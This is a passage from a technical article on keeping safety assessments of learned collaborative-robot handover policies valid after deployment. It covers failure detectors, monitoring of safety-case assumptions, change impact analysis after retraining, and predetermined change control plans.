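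Engineers can save time on the force measurements in a similar way. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* builds a map of how hard an arm hits at different positions and speeds from as few as 27 measurements, or 81 if the engineer takes each one three times. With the map, the engineer can look up the force along a newly learned path in minutes. A heavier part, a different gripper or a path that leaves the mapped area would still require new measurements.

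## How can one tell after deployment that the assessment no longer holds?

A company can test a learned handover for a day, accept it, and still be running it two years later. By then, someone may have moved the tray or retrained the policy, the lamp above the bench may be dimmer, and a different colleague may be reaching for the parts. Changes like these can put the assessment out of date even while the robot delivers parts as usual, so the company needs a way to tell when this has happened.

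### Teaching a robot what looks risky

*ILeSiA* (Vanc, Franzese and colleagues, 2024) describes an early warning system for skills taught by demonstration. A teacher guides the arm through a skill once, and the robot repeats it as a fixed path relative to the object. The teacher watches the first few repetitions and uses a keyboard or buttons on the robot to mark parts of them as safe or risky. The system learns from these labels to estimate the risk in each image from a camera near the gripper. If the estimate exceeds 0.5, the robot stops and calls the teacher.

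The software shrinks each image to 64 by 64 grey pixels, and a neural network compresses it to 32 numbers. Two more numbers describe how far along the path the arm is and how much the image differs from the one recorded at that point in the demonstration. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value from similar examples and also gives the uncertainty of its prediction, turns these 34 numbers into a risk:

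r = μ + σ

Here μ is the predicted label, with 0 for safe and 1 for risky, and σ is the uncertainty. If an image resembles the safe examples, both are small. If it resembles the risky ones, μ is close to 1. If it resembles nothing in the training data, μ returns to 0 but σ rises to 1, so the risk is also high. The robot treats unfamiliar situations as risky, which is a sensible default because a risk assessment covers only the situations that somebody considered.

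Vanc and colleagues tested the system on a task board from a robot competition, using five skills: picking up a peg, placing it, opening a door, moving a slider and picking up a probe. For each skill, they recorded one demonstration and four training runs, of which one was safe and three contained a staged risk, such as a peg turned the wrong way. In 22 further runs, the system classified more than 96% of the labelled images correctly when it had seen that kind of risk in training. Its errors came from details lost in compression. A simpler neural network detected small details better, such as whether the gripper held the peg, but it produced false spikes and didn't react reliably when hands appeared in the picture.

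The 96% is hard to translate into safety. The camera takes 20 images per second, and neighbouring images are almost identical, so one cannot tell from the figure how many of the 22 runs would have ended in a missed risk or an unnecessary stop. People also labelled only a short period at the beginning and end of each run. For new risks, such as hands and tangled cables, the paper gives examples but no detection rate. At the bench, a hand is expected in the picture during every handover, so the system would have to tell whether the hand is in the right place.

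The method also needs the arm to follow the same path every time so that the camera views stay consistent. A policy that passes to the left of the tray ten times and to the right on the eleventh would produce unfamiliar images even if both routes were harmless.

### Detectors for policies that vary their movements

Newer detectors can monitor policies that move the robot differently on each run. Most compute a score that rises when something looks wrong, and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Engineers often set the threshold from successful runs alone so they don't have to collect failures on purpose.

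Suppose the engineer records ten successful handovers and notes the highest score in each. An eleventh successful handover under the same conditions is equally likely to rank anywhere among the eleven, so it has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of scoring higher than the other ten. If the engineer sets the threshold at the highest of the first ten scores, the detector should raise a false alarm in about 9% of successful handovers. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses this method, called conformal prediction, to limit the chance of a false alarm at any point in a successful run, provided that the calibration runs and the later runs come from the same conditions. The method does not limit missed failures, so even a detector that never raised an alarm would meet the false-alarm limit.

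*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) tested several scores for detecting failures, with thresholds that vary during a run. The best scores reached an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, which folded towels and wiped up spills. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing would give 50%. When the researchers crumpled the towel beforehand or used one in a new colour, detectors with thresholds from the familiar conditions sometimes flagged most runs, including successful ones.

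*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) addresses this problem with a second check. Its detector first compares each part of the camera image with what the demonstrations showed at a similar stage of the task. If something looks unusual, a model that interprets images and text receives the current image, a matching image from a demonstration and a map of the suspicious areas. The model then classifies the difference as harmless or as a threat to the task. In a soldering example, this second check removed false alarms but added a few missed failures. The paper gives someone walking in the background as an example of a harmless difference. That is reasonable for a robot pouring coffee, but at a shared bench the safety scanner has to detect a person walking up.

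Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, detect failures by training two copies of the policy on the same data in a different order and measuring how much their proposed movements diverge. The copies should largely agree in situations that the training covered well. On a real arm that placed bowls, stacked them and put a toy brick in a drawer, with unfamiliar objects in the background, this detector caught 60% of failures overall and flagged 13% of successful runs. It caught 86% of failures when placing a bowl but only 30% in the drawer task.

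A detector can also read the policy's internal signals. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on the signals that precede a failure. They used recorded successes and failures to choose thresholds that limit both false alarms and failures not caught in time. The table gives their results for a limit of 20% on false alarms and a target of catching at least 35% of failures before they happen. The other rows come from the real-robot tests by Römer and colleagues.

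| What the detector examines | Where it was tested | Failures missed | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between two copies of the policy | Real robot | 40% | 13% |
| How unfamiliar the camera images are, first method | Real robot | 10% | 51% |
| How unfamiliar the camera images are, second method | Real robot | 2% | 60% |
| Whether successive plans agree | Real robot | 96% | 17% |
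| Internal signals, on tasks used in training | Simulation | 42%, counting late alarms as misses | 10% |
| Internal signals, on new tasks | Simulation | 63%, counting late alarms as misses | 16% |

The last two rows average only 7 of the 14 experiments. In the other seven, the calibration data could not support both targets, and the method reported this instead of setting a threshold. This is useful because an engineer learns before deployment that the detector is not good enough. But such a guarantee requires a lot of data. The simulated experiments used between 158 and 209 labelled runs for calibration, more than half of them failures. On the real robot, only 12 to 14 successful runs were available for calibration each time, which was too few to certify useful limits.

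### Can an alarm count as a safety function?

A detector with error rates like these cannot count as a safety function. If 10 in every 1,000 handovers fail, a detector that catches 60% of the failures misses 4, while a safety function at the level common for robots must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The company can run the detector in addition to its speed and force limits, but its safety case shouldn't rely on the detector.

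Stopping the robot at every alarm would also cause problems. At the table's rates for internal signals on familiar tasks, the detector would catch about 6 of the 10 failures and raise about 103 false alarms, so only one alarm in 19 would be genuine. In the experiments, about nine in ten alarms were genuine, largely because more than half of the simulated runs failed. Each false alarm may bring somebody over to the bench to restart the arm, and the RECOLL project found that its most dangerous situations arose during and after error stops.

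Alarms are more useful as a prompt to re-assess than as a signal to stop the robot, and the company can count them over many handovers. If the detector flags 13% of good handovers under the accepted conditions, the company should expect about 13 alarms per 100 handovers. If the handovers are independent, more than 20 alarms would occur by chance in only about one batch in fifty. If the count rises to 30, the conditions have probably changed, even if every part arrived safely. Similarly, a detector that flags successful runs with a new towel correctly indicates that the robot is no longer working under the conditions in which it was tested.

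However, these detectors can miss a dangerous handover because they look for failed tasks, and a dangerous handover may succeed. If the robot has learned to carry every part with a corner pointing forwards, it will do so in all the successful runs that the engineer uses for calibration, and the detector will treat the corner as normal. The labels in ILeSiA avoid this problem, since a person can mark a run as risky even if the part arrives. Without such labels, the company has to measure the danger more directly, for example by recording contact forces, stopping times and how often the scanner stops the arm.

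### Monitoring the assumptions in the safety case

Each of these measurements supports a particular part of the assessment. If the safety case lists its assumptions, as Rushby recommended for run-time checks, the company can see which part to reopen when one of them fails. A list for the bench might look like this:

| Claim | Assumption behind it | How to monitor it | What to reopen if it fails |
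|---|---|---|---|
| The arm stops before a walking person reaches it | It stops from 0.5 m/s within 0.3 seconds | Time a test stop at the start of each shift | Separation distance |
| A free impact on the chest stays below the limit | The part weighs 2 kg at most | Weigh the part with the gripper | Contact forces and speed limits |
| The arm can trap a hand only in the slow zone | The fixture has not moved | Check its position with a camera | Pinch points and zones |
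| The gripper rarely drops a part | The policy, part and lighting match the tests | Record the software version and count alarms | Grip tests |

If the fixture has moved, the engineer has to examine pinch points again but can keep the measured stopping time. Without a list of what each finding depends on, someone would have to work this out from the original documents or repeat the whole assessment.

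Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, automate part of this. Their method, ENTRUST, is for software that changes its own settings while running. It has seven stages, five of which come before operation:

1. Engineers build mathematical models of the system and its controller, leaving gaps for values that they cannot know yet.
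2. They verify the controller's model, including that it always reaches a safe state if it finds no acceptable setting.
3. They fill in a template for the safety argument with this evidence and mark the places where evidence is still missing.
4. They assemble the controller from the verified models.
5. They install the system and start it.
6. During operation, the controller measures the missing values, checks the possible settings against the requirements and changes the settings if necessary.
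7. The software adds the results of those checks to the argument, which is then complete for the current settings.

The last two stages repeat whenever conditions change, and the system keeps each version of the argument for auditors.

The main example is a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. It must take at least 20 accurate measurements every 10 metres and use no more than 120 joules on its sensors over that distance. The vehicle is travelling at 2.8 m per second with sensors 2 and 3 switched on when sensor 3 slows from four measurements per second to one. At the old settings, the vehicle would take only 13 measurements per 10 metres. The controller calculates the results for 147 combinations of speed and active sensors and discards those that break a requirement. It then picks the best of the rest, which is sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 m per second. The calculations for that choice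 become the new evidence in the argument. If the controller finds no suitable combination within two seconds, the vehicle stops. Before deployment, the engineers proved that this always happens in a model of the controller.

The same approach could work for the stopping time at the bench. Suppose worn brakes lengthen the morning's test stop from 0.3 to 0.35 seconds. The scanner's trigger distance of 0.77 m is then too short, so the evidence for the first claim in the table no longer holds. If the company has also assessed a slower mode of 0.4 m per second, the controller can calculate that this mode needs a trigger distance of only 0.70 m with the worn brakes, switch to it and record the calculation. The robot can then keep working until the engineer looks at the brakes.

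A newly learned motion is much harder to handle this way. ENTRUST needs a model that predicts how the system will behave once a few missing values are known, and nobody has such a model for a large neural network. The number of settings must also stay small. Checking the vehicle's 147 combinations took less than 1.5 seconds, but the time grows exponentially with the number of sensors, and Calinescu and colleagues consider this version suitable for up to hundreds of combinations. They also assume that the requirements are correct, so the method would not detect a hazard missing from the original list. At the bench, software could select among speeds that an engineer has already assessed, but a person would still have to judge a new way of holding the part.

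Camilli and colleagues also propose updating the list of risks. They would use the results of their simulated search to revise the estimated likelihood that the person and the robot come too close. If most close calls happen in dim light, for example, the engineer would raise the estimate for dim light and retrain the camera system. A company would also have to include data from the real bench.

### Working out what a retrained policy affects

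Retraining is easy to detect because the software version changes, but it's much harder to establish what else has changed. Engineers call that second task change impact analysis. IEC 61508, the general standard on safety-related electronic systems, requires this analysis before anyone modifies such a system. If the change has an impact on safety, the engineers return to the stage of development it affects and repeat the later stages.

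In ordinary software, engineers can trace which parts of a program use the changed part, but this is harder in a neural network because the same parameters help produce many different movements. Römer and colleagues note that a general-purpose robot policy can lose skills if developers fine-tune it only on new demonstrations. They therefore mix old data into each round of training, where it made up about half the data in their real-robot tests. At the bench, teaching the robot to take parts from a second tray could unintentionally make it worse at taking them from the first.

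The engineer should therefore assume that retraining affects every task that shares the network, until tests show otherwise. For other changes, the analysis can be narrower:

| Change at the bench | What it can affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new demonstrations | Every motion that comes from the same policy | Test runs for the new task and the old ones |
| New camera or lamp | What the policy and the alarm detector receive as input | Test runs and the detector's calibration |
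| Stiffer arm controller | Contact forces and how closely the arm follows its commands | Force measurements and test runs |
| Update to the safety controller | Every claim that relies on its limits | Validation of those safety functions |
| New wording on the operator's screen | How people respond to the robot | A check with the people who use it |

An engineer can start with a quick comparison by feeding camera images from old runs into both the old policy and the new one. If the new policy outputs a grip 4 cm further along the part, the engineer knows to check the grip before the arm moves. But old recordings contain only situations that the old policy reached. After a second or two, the new one may take the arm into situations that were never recorded, so agreement on the recordings can't replace real runs.

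Companies can also limit how many assessments retraining affects by giving each handover its own policy file. Retraining one policy then leaves the others unchanged, which companies can prove by comparing the files before and after. A single large model for all tasks doesn't offer this separation, although it may learn each new task from fewer demonstrations.

Alarm detectors can also go out of date when the policy changes. The one by Podolinsky and colleagues uses the internal signals of a particular network, so it would need retraining when that network changes. Training it took 6.8 seconds on one graphics card, but somebody first has to collect and label new runs, including failures. A detector that compares camera images with the demonstrations, such as the one by Rolland and colleagues, could keep working after the policy is retrained because it doesn't depend on the policy's internal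 signals, provided that the demonstrations still show how the task should look.

### Approving changes before they happen

A company that expects to retrain often can decide in advance which changes it will allow and what tests they must pass. Article 43 of the EU's AI Act already permits a similar approach for high-risk systems that keep learning after they go on the market. Changes that the provider determined in advance do not need a new conformity assessment, but the provider must describe them at the first assessment and document how the system will continue to meet the requirements.

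The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed scheme for medical devices. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. For software that uses AI, the FDA asks for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission. It still needs one to make a change outside the plan or to release a version that fails the agreed tests.

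For the bench, such a plan could allow retraining on new demonstrations with the same part, gripper, controller and movement space. Each new policy would have to complete 300 handovers to a dummy hand without carrying the part corner first or dropping it. It would also have to repeat a smaller set of tests from the old trays and keep the elbow at least a stated distance from the shelf. If it failed any test, the robot would return to the previous policy. A heavier part or a higher speed limit would be outside the plan and need a new assessment.

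The plan also has to limit how often the company may try again. A policy that goes wrong in 1% of handovers has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without a problem. If the company trained 60 such policies, one each night, about three would pass. A company that keeps retraining until something passes may therefore select an unsafe policy that passed by chance. A record of failed attempts would expose this, as would a second test with fresh trials before the robot goes back to work.

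There appears to be no published plan of this kind for a collaborative robot that learns from demonstration. The AI Act's rule does not apply directly to machinery because the Digital Omnibus moved machines out of most of the Act, but the Commission could include a similar rule in the requirements it still has to draft. The Machinery Regulation already has a similar provision, under which a change that the manufacturer foresaw or planned is not a substantial modification. However, the FDA reviews a medical manufacturer's plan before anyone relies on it, while for most robot cells the manufacturer would approve its own. The plan would be more convincing if a customer, an insurer or an outside assessor checked the tests before the first retraining.

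### What to assess when a robot has no fixed tasks

A plan for retraining depends on somebody knowing which tasks the robot will perform. This is difficult with general-purpose robot models, which are large networks trained on many tasks, because the robot attempts whatever a person asks for in words. If the colleague asks for "the long bracket" instead of the usual part, the robot may start a new task with no demonstration to assess and no retraining to mark the change.

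The evidence so far is against using a single assessment of the robot and its model for every task. Römer and colleagues write that such models may do well at some tasks and fail completely at others, without identifying which tasks they have mastered. An average success rate over many tasks is therefore a poor guide to performance on the task at the bench. That average also leaves out hazards around the robot, such as a hot workpiece or a nearby wall.

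Engineers could instead assess each skill, such as grasping or stacking, and let the robot combine the approved ones. But simulated tests by Podolinsky and colleagues suggest that evidence about a skill doesn't automatically carry over to a new task that uses it. Their failure detector's score for catching failures early, where 100 is perfect, was about 68 on familiar tasks, 40 on new tasks whose skills had mostly occurred in its training, and 39 on tasks that needed a completely new skill. These scores measure the detector's performance rather than the safety of the robot's movements.

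Developers still present their evidence task by task. Generalist gave its general model extra robot data for each task it reports, and Google DeepMind's results include separate success rates for individual tasks. This fits the current robot standard, which applies to robot applications. But it can be hard to define what counts as a single task when people give instructions in words. Römer and colleagues reworded instructions in five steps, from slight changes to large ones, and one model's success rate varied along with its measured uncertainty. "Pass her the part" and "quickly, give her that" might therefore lead to different movements at the same bench.

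A robot's own uncertainty can help predict which tasks will go badly, but it is too weak a predictor to decide whether a task is safe to attempt. In the same study, the disagreement between two copies of a policy, measured before the arm moved, had a rank correlation with failure of 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 for three different models, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking. This is good enough to decide where to collect more demonstrations, which was the researchers' main use for it. They also point out that a task can look simple and still be difficult because of how the objects touch.

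Assessing the workplace is more promising. The engineer would set limits on speed, force and movement space and list the permitted objects, tools and instructions, and the robot would have to refuse anything else. Zhang and colleagues describe similar research systems, in which a language model selects the action, a compliant controller carries it out and a separate safety filter checks the commands. An instruction such as "do not exceed 5 N on cable" would have to become a numerical limit in the safety layer, because general models still get forces, permitted areas and tolerances wrong. The survey attributes this partly to a lack of detailed recordings of failures and near misses.

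Groups working on humanoid robots have concentrated instead on balance. A humanoid can fall over when somebody cuts its power, so the usual emergency stop may injure someone. ISO's project 25785-1 covers industrial robots that have to balance actively, and in 2025 an IEEE study group recommended work on classification, stability and interaction with people. A humanoid has to balance in every task, so it makes sense to assess much of its balance once for each robot model. But its stopping time depends partly on its balancing policy, so a software update to that policy could invalidate the separation distance for every task.

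Companies appear to have no standard yet for assessing a robot for tasks that nobody has listed. EU law also expects a machine to have well-defined operations. A company that buys a general-purpose robot for the bench would therefore have to limit it to assessed tasks first, for example by replacing free-form spoken requests with a menu of ten assessed handovers. If the colleague wants an eleventh, somebody has to check it and add it to the menu.
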